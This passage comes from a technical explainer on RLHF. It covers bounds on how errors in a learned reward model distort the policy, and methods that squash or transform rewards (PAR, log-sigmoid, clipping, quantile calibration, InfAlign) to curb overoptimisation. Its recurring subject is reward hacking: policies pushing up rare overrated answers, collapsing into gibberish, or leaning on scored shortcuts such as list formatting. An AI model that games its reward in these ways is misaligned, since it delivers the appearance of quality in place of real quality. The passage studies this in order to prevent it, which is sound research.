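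The first term on the right lies between −ε/β and ε/β. Each constant Z is a sum over answers, and each term in Z₁ is between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β) times the matching term in Z₂. The sums must therefore be within the same factors of each other, so log Z₁ and log Z₂ also differ by at most ε/β. Together,

|log π₁(y) − log π₂(y)| ≤ 2ε/β.

With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.22. With β = 0.05, the factor can be as large as 55. Adding the same number to every score has no effect, so the bound still holds if we replace 2ε with the spread of the differences (the largest minus the smallest).

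If r₁ is the true reward and r₂ the learned reward, the bound limits how much errors in the learned reward can change the policy. It works well when every error is small compared with β, but ε must be at least as large as the worst error on any answer, however rare. D's error is 9 points, so at β = 1 the bound allows probabilities to change by a factor of exp(18), or about 66 million. Using the spread of the errors reduces this to exp(9), or about 8,100. Even this tighter bound has to allow a harmful change, because D's probability actually rises by a factor of about 3,300, from 0.0002 to 0.60.

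Ordinary testing can miss D, so it would not reveal ε. Nobody can check every text a language model could write to find the largest error.

The bound also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured how far short of the optimum training falls, using a 7-billion-parameter model and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Within the range of KL divergence they studied, the optimum would have raised the learned reward by 2.76. Best-of-n raised it by 2.72, but the best runs of PPO and of GRPO, a PPO variant without a value network, raised it by only 2.08 and 2.12. When two runs stop short of their optima, the resulting policies can differ by more or less than the optimal policies do.

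### How much true reward does an error cost?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive the exact loss from training on the wrong reward. Write r* for the true reward, e for the learned reward minus the true reward, and π* for the KL-penalised optimum under the true reward. Their result is equivalent to

loss = −Cov(r*, exp(e/β)) / E[exp(e/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over answers from π*. The loss is the trained policy's regret against π*. It is large when the learned reward overrates bad answers, and the exponential lets even very rare answers dominate. In the example, π* gives D about twice in 10,000 answers, but D contributes 1.48 of the denominator's total of 2.48. That share, 60%, is also D's probability after training on the learned reward.

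The same error causes a larger loss as β decreases. In the example, the loss is 0.04 at β = 10, 0.46 at β = 2 and 2.59 at β = 1. But a larger error does not always cause a larger loss. If the learned reward were twice the true reward, the policy would move further toward good answers, as it would with half the KL penalty, and the loss would be negative.

For bounded rewards, a second result gives an upper limit:

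loss ≤ (W/β) × (standard deviation of r*) × (root-mean-square of e).

The last two quantities are measured on answers from the reference policy. W is the largest factor by which training on the true reward, the learned reward or any weighted average of the two can raise an answer's probability. This bound uses a typical error instead of the worst one used in 2ε/β, but it is still loose for D because W is large. The root-mean-square error is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.85 and W is about 60, so the bound is 46 points, even though the true rewards of the four answers span only 5.

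For a language model, W could be far larger. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W is at most exp(2B/β). It is also at most one divided by the smallest probability the reference policy gives any answer. One divided by the answer's probability would be about 10³⁰ for a 100-token answer whose tokens each had probability one half. A small average error on ordinary answers therefore guarantees little unless something else keeps W small. The experiments with PPO and best-of-n do not test this bound, because they measure success with the same learned reward they optimise.

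Averaging several reward models is one way to reduce the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n independently trained models, the expected gap in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the models' errors cancel out on average. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover systematic errors. For example, averaging will not help if every model has learned to overrate D.

More comparisons may not reveal a systematic error either. Suppose annotators compare answers that show their reasoning only with one another, and short direct answers only with one another. Adding the same number to every reasoned answer's score then leaves the predictions for every observed pair unchanged, but it changes how often the policy shows its reasoning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that reward models need data on how strongly people prefer an answer. That may help, but Bradley–Terry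 comparisons carry some of this information, because an answer wins more often when it scores two points higher than its rival than when it scores one point higher. In this example, comparing answers across the two groups would fix the problem.

### What changes with finite data

Algorithmic stability concerns a different source of error, the limited number of training prompts. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), Li, Yi and colleagues consider replacing one of the n training prompts and measure the largest resulting change in the policy's KL-penalised reward on any prompt. They use this to prove that the policy's shortfall against the best possible policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

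This guarantee applies to the true reward only because the theory assumes that training uses it. The theory also assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, and that the training prompts cover nearly all the directions in which those features vary. It further assumes that there are no more possible answers than features, which is unrealistic for a language model. If training used a faulty learned reward instead, the theorem would at best show that the policy does nearly as well as possible on the faulty reward.

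The results for actual training algorithms include an additional error that shrinks slowly with the number of steps. Reducing it to about 1/√n takes at most about n² steps when each step uses all the prompts, and n⁴ when each step uses one. For n = 1,000 prompts, these limits are a million and a trillion steps, respectively, though fewer may be enough in practice. The simulations, with 24 and 32 features, are consistent with the predicted 1/√n rate.

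*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) allows for errors in the learned reward. A developer measures a policy's score by using the learned reward on a sample of prompts and answers. The paper divides the difference between this score and the policy's KL-penalised true reward into three parts: sampling error, error in the learned reward, and error from clipping the KL penalty.

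The bound on the reward error follows from rewriting an average over the policy's answers as a weighted average over the reference policy's answers. When the prompts come from the same distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] × √E_ref[e²].

The first factor is 1 for the reference policy and grows as the policy moves toward answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. For the policy that gives D 60% of the time, it is about 6.0. The second factor is the root-mean-square error, 0.9, so the bound is 5.40. The learned reward overstates this policy's true reward by 5.38, just under the bound.

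The bound requires the training data's distribution to give some probability to every answer the policy can produce. As Tang and colleagues note, developers also usually can't compute the root-mean-square error from comparisons, because it depends on the unknown true reward. Even if they could, the bound would only show how misleading the learned reward is for a particular policy, and a policy can be bad even if its score is accurate.

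Developers estimate the KL penalty from log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) on sampled answers, and often clip this log ratio to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme samples do not dominate the estimate. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so lowering τ reduces it. But clipping also changes the objective, and more data does not remove the resulting error. After training on the learned reward, the log ratio for D is about 4.1. With τ = 2, the penalty would count less than half of that, even though D is the answer that most needs penalising.

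### What a reward modification must change

A reward modification can improve these bounds by making the errors smaller, or by limiting how far the policy can move toward the answers where the errors occur. Lowering D's score from 6 to 2 does both. The table compares the results at β = 1.

| Quantity | D scores 6 | D scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on D | 9 | 5 |
| Root-mean-square error under the reference policy | 0.9 | 0.5 |
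| Probability of D after training | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Loss in true reward | 2.59 | 0.11 |
| Upper bound on the loss from Monteiro Paes and colleagues | 46 | 1.2 |
| Overstatement of the policy's true reward | 5.38 | 0.13 |
| Upper bound on the overstatement from Tang and colleagues | 5.40 | 0.66 |

The errors fall by less than half, but the bound on the loss falls by a factor of about 40. Most of the improvement comes from the policy moving less far toward D. By contrast, a modification that made the scores of common answers more accurate could lower the root-mean-square error without reducing D's probability much.

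A developer can limit how far the policy moves without knowing which scores are wrong. If the highest and lowest learned rewards for a prompt differ by at most L, training to the KL-penalised optimum cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(L/β). With L = 2 and β = 1, the factor is at most 7.4, so an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can reach at most 7.4%, even if it is excellent.

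## What does bounding or squashing the reward achieve?

Developers can limit the range of the learned reward by passing every score through a function before training. This limits how much the policy can gain by pursuing a high score, whether or not the answer deserves it. The functions take only the score as input, so they cannot distinguish an overrated answer from an excellent one with the same score. Some of these functions come from routine data processing, and others come from the Bradley–Terry model.

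### Clipping and linear scaling

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several functions for bounding or squashing the reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Here, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the learned reward.

- Clipping replaces any score above μ + s with μ + s, and any score below μ − s with μ − s.
- Min-max scaling computes (r − min)/(max − min), so scores run from 0 to 1.
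- Mean-std scaling computes (r − μ)/s, which sets the typical size of the scores but puts no limit on extreme ones.

The table applies them to the four answers, using the reference policy's mean of 0.74 and standard deviation of 0.93.

| Function | Scores of A, B, C, D | Probability of D at β = 1 | Average true reward at β = 1 | Average true reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 6 | 0.60 | −1.26 | −3.00 |
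| Mean-std | −0.79, 0.28, 1.35, 5.63 | 0.67 | −1.57 | −3.00 |
| Min-max | 0, 0.17, 0.33, 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 | −2.85 |
| Clipping | 0, 1, 1.67, 1.67 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 1.75 |

Mean-std and min-max scaling only shift and multiply the scores, so they have the same effect as changing β. Here, mean-std scaling multiplies β by 0.93 and makes the result slightly worse. Min-max scaling multiplies β by 6 because D's score sets the maximum. This scaling also shrinks the gaps between A, B and C, which the reward model had scored correctly.

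Clipping does best in this example because the ceiling falls below C's score. C and D then tie, and the policy produces them in the same 19 to 1 ratio as the reference policy. But the ceiling depends on the running statistics. Once the policy reaches the optimum at β = 1, its answers have a mean score of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.04. Recomputing the ceiling from those answers raises it to about 2.37, and D's clipped reward again exceeds C's. A tie also discards information whenever the highest-scoring answer is the best one.

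### The log-sigmoid of a centred reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a function from an explicit goal. They choose a comparison answer for each prompt and count another answer as good if a judge would prefer it to that one. The goal is a policy that samples from the reference policy's answers, conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·P(good | y). An exponent controls how strongly goodness counts:

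π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·P(good | y)^(1/β).

The KL-penalised optimum for a reward u is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(u(y)/β). The two formulas agree if u(y) = log P(good | y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(good | y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the comparison answer's reward, so the function is

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

u rises by almost a full point for each extra point of r when r is far below r_ref, but flattens and approaches zero when r is above it. Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers that beat the comparison answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, though few people would notice the improvement. Training on the transformed reward multiplies those odds by only 1.01.

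Subtracting r_ref is essential because the comparisons do not fix the zero point of a prompt's scores. Without centring, if a prompt's scores were all 10 points higher, all its answers would fall on the flat part of the curve. In the experiments, the log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because it does not change the optimum.

The theorem guarantees that the exact optimum meets the stated goal if the Bradley–Terry model holds for the reward in use. With a learned reward, "good" means good according to the reward model's scores. With r_ref = 1, D has a 99% chance of beating the comparison answer under the learned reward but a 2% chance under the true reward. The trained policy still gets an average true reward of 0.92 at β = 1. Training on the same transformation of the true reward would give 1.01, so D's error lowers the average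 true reward by only 0.09, compared with 2.59 when the policy trains on raw scores.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref to an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that". They trained reward models with 220 million parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at many values of β. Two other models judged the results. At every KL divergence from the reference policy, policies trained on the transformed reward had a higher win rate than those trained on the raw reward. A transformation that merely kept the policy closer to its starting point would show no advantage at equal KL.

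The transformed policies also relied less on two shortcuts that the reward models scored highly: formatting helpful answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. One of the two judges was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share errors that come from the annotators, but the other, a prompted PaLM 2 model, does not have that problem.

### Combining several rewards

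Developers often want an answer to satisfy several requirements at once. The usual method is to take a weighted sum of the rewards for each requirement, so a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on another.

Suppose one answer beats the comparison answers 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on this sum favours neither. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that an answer is good on both counts is the product of its two probabilities, which is 0.81 for the balanced answer and about 0.45 for the other. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards gives the logarithm of this product, so training on them favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1.

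Independence here applies to the judgements of a single answer, so helpful answers can still be more or less likely to be harmless than unhelpful ones. Independence would fail if, for example, a judge who found an answer harmful also tended to mark it down for helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues tested the sum of transformed rewards with PPO and with best-of-n for n up to 191. For a single reward, the transformation cannot affect best-of-n, because it preserves the order of the scores. Adding two transformed rewards can order the answers differently from adding the raw rewards, and in the tests it produced more answers that beat the reference policy's median on both requirements. The improvement also appeared at low KL divergence, where little overoptimisation occurs, so Wang and colleagues attribute it to the better way of combining the rewards.

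### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which omits the logarithm:

u(y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref).

PAR rewards lie between 0 and 1. By default, PAR draws ten answers to each prompt from the reference policy, applies a sigmoid to the policy answer's score minus each of their scores, and averages the ten results. The average PAR reward is then the reward model's estimate of how often the policy's answers would beat the reference policy's. If the reward model were accurate, maximising this average would maximise the policy's true win rate, though a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are.

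Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly and then levels off. As part of their evidence, they compared the reward model's win probabilities with a separate judge's verdicts. The two rose together up to a probability of about 0.8, above which the relationship weakened. Very high scores therefore carried little information about quality, so training a policy to reach them would do little to improve its outputs.

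With r_ref = 1, PAR gives the four answers scores of 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. D's lead over C falls from four points to about a quarter of a point, but D still ranks first.

| β | Probability of D, PAR | Average true reward, PAR | Probability of D, log-sigmoid | Average true reward, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.52 | −0.62 |

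Overoptimisation still occurs after squashing the scores, but at smaller values of β. Each squashing function also changes the scale of the reward, so comparing methods at the same β can be misleading. A later section compares them at the best β for each.

### What PAR's variance theorem proves

PPO's value network has to predict the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

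G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Predictions are harder to learn when returns vary widely. Theorem 3.1 in the PAR paper states that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, the variance of the return G_t is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

If every reward lies in [−1, 1], the terms of the discounted return are at most 1, γ, γ² and so on in absolute value. Their sum is at most 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the return lies in an interval of width 2/(1 − γ). By Popoviciu's inequality, the variance of the return is at most a quarter of the square of this width, which is 1/(1 − γ)².

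The proof does not depend on the sigmoid. The theorem also holds for min-max scaling and for 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which reverses the ranking of the answers. The theorem therefore supports bounding a reward in general, but it gives no reason to prefer PAR and does not concern the true reward.

The bound also has to cover the KL penalty, since per-token rewards include it. The penalty has no upper limit in principle, because the policy can make a token arbitrarily more likely than the reference policy does. The proof therefore assumes a sufficiently small KL coefficient. This assumption is harmless in practice, because at the 0.005 used in the main experiments, a token's penalty reaches 1 only if the policy makes that token e²⁰⁰ times as likely as the reference policy does.

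The discount factor causes more trouble, because the bound is infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting in RLHF, and one million at 0.999, the value used in the experiments. A direct argument gives a much tighter bound. PAR gives its reward only at the last token, so apart from the KL penalties the return is a single number between 0 and 1, and Popoviciu's inequality limits its variance to 1/4 at any γ. In the example, PAR reduces the variance of the reward under the reference policy from 0.87 to 0.035. D's share of that variance falls from 32% to 9%, so a rare, extreme score should have less influence on the value network.

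### A cap on how far any answer can rise

The next guarantee does not come from the PAR paper. It follows from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, as the special case of the previous section's range limit in which scores lie between 0 and 1. For a reward u in that range,

π(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(u(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(u(y)/β).

The numerator is at most e^(1/β), because u(y) is at most 1. Every exponential in Z is at least 1, because u is never negative, and the reference probabilities sum to one, so Z is at least 1. Therefore

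π(y) ≤ e^(1/β)·π_ref(y).

Adding the inequality over several answers extends it to any group of answers, such as all those that contain a particular flaw.

At β = 1, the cap is a factor of 2.7, so D's probability cannot exceed 2.7% whatever score the reward model gives it. Since D's true reward is −3, D can lower the policy's average true reward by at most about 0.08. To calculate such a limit, a developer must know roughly how often the reference policy gives bad answers and how bad they are, but need not know which scores are wrong. The cap also applies to good answers, so C's probability cannot exceed 52%.

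The cap weakens quickly as β falls. For an answer with a reference probability of 1%, it allows any probability once β is below about 0.22. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and D reaches 38%. At the PAR experiments' coefficient of 0.005, the factor is about 10⁸⁷, so even a flaw that appears in one reference answer in a million could dominate the output. The cap therefore cannot explain why PAR worked in those experiments.

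A similar limit applies to the log-sigmoid reward, even though it has no lower bound. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the KL-penalised optimum exists for any reward with an upper bound, and the log-sigmoid never exceeds zero. If r_ref is the 85th percentile, at least 15% of reference answers have σ(r − r_ref) of one half or more, so Z is at least 0.15·2^(−1/β), and no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 2^(1/β)/0.15. This limit is about 13 at β = 1, which is looser than PAR's cap, and about 6,800 at β = 0.1, which is tighter.

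These limits depend on each answer receiving one reward. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a counterexample for agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and stop at a random time. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy picks the rewarded action 73% of the time, so each repetition of that action multiplies the sequence's likelihood ratio between the optimal and reference policies by 1.46. After ten repetitions in a row the ratio is about 45, and it grows without limit as the sequence gets longer.

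Bounding the reward also rules out a failure that a KL penalty alone may not prevent. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extremely large errors are rare but not negligible. They prove that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the base model. Such a policy can give an answer with an extremely high score so rarely that the KL penalty barely increases. If scores are capped at 1, an answer given one time in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average. However, they found that the tails of actual reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, so this protection may matter more for future rewards than for present ones.

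Bounding the scores also limits how much the policy can raise their average. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the limit of √(2·KL) standard deviations for normally distributed rewards also applies to any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Scores between 0 and 1 meet this condition when compared with a normal distribution of standard deviation 1/2, so their average can rise by at most √(KL/2). This limit applies to the reward being optimised, not to the true reward.

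### PAR in experiments

The main experiment in the November 2026 revision of the PAR paper used Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model started from the same base model and ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts with PPO, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with those of the reference policy. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. WARM is the only method in the table that changes the reward model itself, by averaging the weights of five separately trained reward models.

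| Method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| WARM | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% |

The result for the unshaped reward was near zero because the policy had collapsed by the end of the epoch. Asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, one collapsed policy strung together technical words such as "holographic compass landmarks". An earlier checkpoint would have done far better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate and mainly gives developers longer to stop training before quality declines. When they trained the three best methods for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's held steady.

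Min-max scaling came within four points of PAR after one epoch, which suggests that much of the gain comes from bounding the reward. Centring also mattered, as a sigmoid of the uncentred reward did much worse than PAR. PAR worked about as well with one reference answer per prompt as with ten.

The poor result for the log-sigmoid seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found it better than the raw reward at every KL divergence. But they tried many values of β, whereas the main PAR experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.005. The two experiments also used different models, data and judges. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so very bad answers can produce large negative returns, which may have made returns harder for the value network to predict.

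In further experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four base models on about 43,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. They used PPO, GRPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also uses a value network but does not clip its updates. The win rates below are again against the reference policy.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | PAR improved steadily; unshaped declined | PAR about 74%; unshaped fell to 40% | Both stable |
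| Gemma2-9B | PAR stable; unshaped fell to zero | PAR improved modestly; unshaped fell to zero | Both declined slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | PAR stayed above 60%; unshaped collapsed | Both stable | PAR ended near 62%; unshaped near 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved | Both stable, with little improvement | PAR about 81%; unshaped about 84% |

Every collapse in the table occurred in unshaped training with an algorithm that uses a value network, and PAR prevented all of them. This fits the idea that bounded returns help the value network. Where unshaped training was already stable, PAR added little. Direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward model during training, often matched or beat both PAR and unshaped training. With Llama3.1-8B it reached about 74%, well above either GRPO run.

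To check the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the paper's authors labelled 200 pairs of answers from the Gemma2-2B run with PPO and PAR. They gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, and each agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the pairs. This supports the judge's overall win rate for PAR, but the check did not include answers from unshaped training.

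### Why the effect is smaller under GRPO

GRPO has no value network to destabilise, and it partly undoes the squashing. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers each answer's probability.

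Suppose a group contains A, B twice, C and D. With raw scores, D's advantage is 1.91 and C's is zero, so the update promotes D and leaves C alone. With PAR, D's advantage is 1.61 and C's is 0.54. PAR cuts D's lead over C from 4 points to 0.26, but dividing by the group's much smaller standard deviation widens it to 1.07, compared with 1.91 for raw scores. GRPO removes any change in the overall scale of the rewards, so the improvement comes from the change in their relative gaps, and the e^(1/β) cap does not apply to GRPO.

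Changing the relative gaps can still help. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes an image-generation test in which training on a model's raw scores pushed the pictures toward a dark style. Replacing each score with the share of the group's other images that it beat greatly reduced the drift. If the higher score wins each comparison and ties count as half, D in the group above gets an advantage of 1.45 and C gets 0.73. D still comes first, but the size of its lead in the raw scores no longer matters.

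### Squashing can slow learning

A policy learns from differences between rewards, so a function that shrinks those differences can slow learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim that holds even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Their result concerns the reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's answers to a prompt. It is low when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

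For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by eight therefore doubles the bound. The bound applies to both the learned and the true reward, because how fast either can rise depends on how quickly the policy changes.

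Because language models use a softmax to turn internal scores into probabilities, the gradient of the objective is close to zero when reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. They assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the constant in their bound depends on the length of the answers and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters.

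One experiment tested squashing directly. It used a large reward model as the true reward, then compressed the gaps between its scores without changing their order. The compressed reward was therefore perfectly accurate, but its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the original. When Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, was trained on the compressed reward, the true reward rose much more slowly than with several learned reward models whose accuracy on the policy's own answers was only about 65% but whose variance was around 0.6. Over the first two epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse through overoptimisation.

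Razin and colleagues put all rewards on the same scale before comparing variances, and squashing does not always lower the variance measured this way. In the four-answer example, rescaling the raw scores to run from 0 to 1 gives a variance of only 0.024 under the reference policy, because D's extreme score leaves A, B and C close together. Rescaling the PAR scores the same way gives 0.066. PAR separates the common answers better here because r_ref lies among their scores.

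Squashing the reward has a drawback when most answers to a prompt score far from r_ref. If r_ref is 1 and a policy mostly produces answers scoring 6 and 8, PAR gives them 0.993 and 0.999, so training barely favours the second, even if it is better. Likewise, answers scoring 5 and 7 points below r_ref receive 0.007 and 0.001 under PAR. The log-sigmoid keeps these low-scoring answers almost two points apart, so it still pushes the policy away from the worst ones.

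Multiplying the rewards back up does not reliably solve the problem. A factor of c multiplies the variance by c², but in practice training estimates the gradient from samples, and the factor also enlarges the noise in those estimates. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results. Multiplying by c also loosens the e^(1/β) cap to e^(c/β).

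## Can a reward transformation be proved optimal for a stated goal?

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid transformation from a stated goal. Researchers have since derived transformations from other goals, such as performing well when a model generates several answers and keeps the best one.

### A reward for each way of using the model

Developers may use a trained model with best-of-n sampling. An attacker may repeat a forbidden request and keep the most harmful answer. Any such inference procedure turns the policy π into a new distribution T(π) over final answers, and ordinary training does not account for this change. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked which reward to train on when developers know the procedure in advance.

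Their goal is a high win rate. To measure it, draw one final answer from T(π) and one from T(π_ref), and count how often the first has the higher reward, with ties counting as half. Writing this as win(π), the aim is to maximise

win(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The penalty applies to π and not to T(π), because the model should remain suitable for other uses.

For every procedure, reward model and β, some transformed reward R makes ordinary KL-penalised training produce the best policy for this goal (Lemma 1). To prove this, let π* be that best policy and set R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). The optimum of KL-penalised training, π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z, is then π*. The same argument works for any goal that has a best policy, but it doesn't help anyone find R, because the formula for R contains π*.

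Theorem 1 gives two conditions that R and π* must satisfy together:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β),

R(y) = ∂win(π)/∂π(y), evaluated at π = π*.

The second condition sets an answer's reward equal to how fast the win rate rises as the policy gives that answer more probability. Both conditions come from setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one. They are circular because R depends on π* and π* depends on R. A developer could try updating R and π* in turn, but this would require sums over every possible text, and Balashankar and colleagues do not know whether it would reach the optimum.

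The circularity disappears when the model gives a single sampled answer. The win rate is then Σ π(y)·q(y), where q(y) is the chance that y beats a random answer from the reference policy. The derivative with respect to π(y) is q(y), which does not depend on π, so training on q(y) is exactly optimal for win rate. Azar and colleagues had already observed this in 2023.

### Replacing scores with quantiles

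Quantile calibration replaces r(y) with q(y), the quantile of answer y among the reference policy's answers. PAR also compares each answer with reference answers, but it uses a sigmoid to score each comparison on a continuous scale, whereas quantile calibration counts only wins, losses and ties.

In the four-answer example, D outscores A, B and C, which make up 99% of reference answers, and ties with itself in the remaining 1%. A tie counts as half, so D's quantile is 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995.

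| Answer | Learned reward | Quantile under the learned reward | Quantile under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| C | 2 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| D | 6 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Calibration removes the effect of the error's size, because D would have the same quantile whether its learned reward were 2.1 or 6,000. But calibration still ranks D first when it should be last, and D's quantile is wrong by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

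| β | Probability of D after training on quantiles | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | over 0.99 | −3.00 |

As with PAR, overoptimisation still occurs at small β. The gap between two answers with neighbouring ranks is half their combined reference probability, so D leads C by only 0.10. Calibration also discards correct gaps in the learned reward. The one-point gaps between A and B and between B and C become 0.40 and 0.245.

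Balashankar and colleagues compared scores with ranks on ten prompts and found that the relationship varied across prompts. Calibration puts all prompts on the same scale, so a given β has a similar effect on each. It also undoes any strictly increasing transformation that a developer applied earlier, because it uses only the order of the scores.

Balashankar and colleagues estimated q(y) by drawing 100 reference answers to each training prompt and calculating the fraction that scored below y. With 95% probability, the estimates for all answers to a prompt are within 0.14 of their exact quantiles. That error could exceed the gap between C and D. The estimate may tie two answers with different learned rewards, but it never reverses their order.

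Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a stock phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred answers in the training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the rejected answer. The calibrated models were more accurate. But exact calibration keeps the order of any two answers to a prompt, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as ties or differences in how they trained the calibrated models.

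### Transformations for best-of-n and for attacks

For procedures that select answers by rank, Balashankar and colleagues train on Φ(q(y)), where Φ is chosen to suit the procedure. They assume that there are no ties and that each answer has negligible probability. The quantiles q(y) of reference answers are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. The win rate and the KL divergence depend only on Φ, β and the procedure, so a developer can search for a good Φ in a toy problem where each answer is a number between 0 and 1.

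For best-of-n, the optimal function satisfies

Φ(u) = −n²·∫_u^1 F(v)^(n−1)·v^(n−1) dv,

where F(v) is the share of the trained policy's answers with quantiles up to v. F depends on Φ in turn, so Balashankar and colleagues solved the equation by repeated substitution. Simple exponentials did almost as well. For best-of-4 they used e^(10u), which is nearly flat at low quantiles and steep near the top, because best-of-4 usually discards weak answers anyway. For an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers, they used −e^(−10u), which is steepest at the bottom.

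They tested these functions by training PaLM 2 models with PPO on dialogue and summarisation data. Compared with the best competing method, the best-of-4 win rate rose by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness rose by up to 5%. With no inference procedure, plain quantiles improved the win rate on the two dialogue tasks and matched the best methods on summaries. The toy problem was also useful for prediction, since e^(5u) did better than e^(10u) for best-of-2 and worse for best-of-4.

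A larger PaLM 2 reward model, which agreed with human choices about 77% of the time, judged all these comparisons. The gains therefore carried over to a different model from the one used to train the policy. However, Balashankar and colleagues trained the larger model on the same preference datasets, so both models may have learned the same mistakes from the annotators.

### Training for the best of k answers

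Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. To control this effect, called sharpening, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study the goal of maximising the average highest reward among k answers, minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that ordinary training has exactly the same optimum if it replaces each reward r with

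S(r) = k·∫_(−∞)^r F(u)^(k−1) du,

where F(u) is the probability that an answer from the optimal policy has a reward of at most u.

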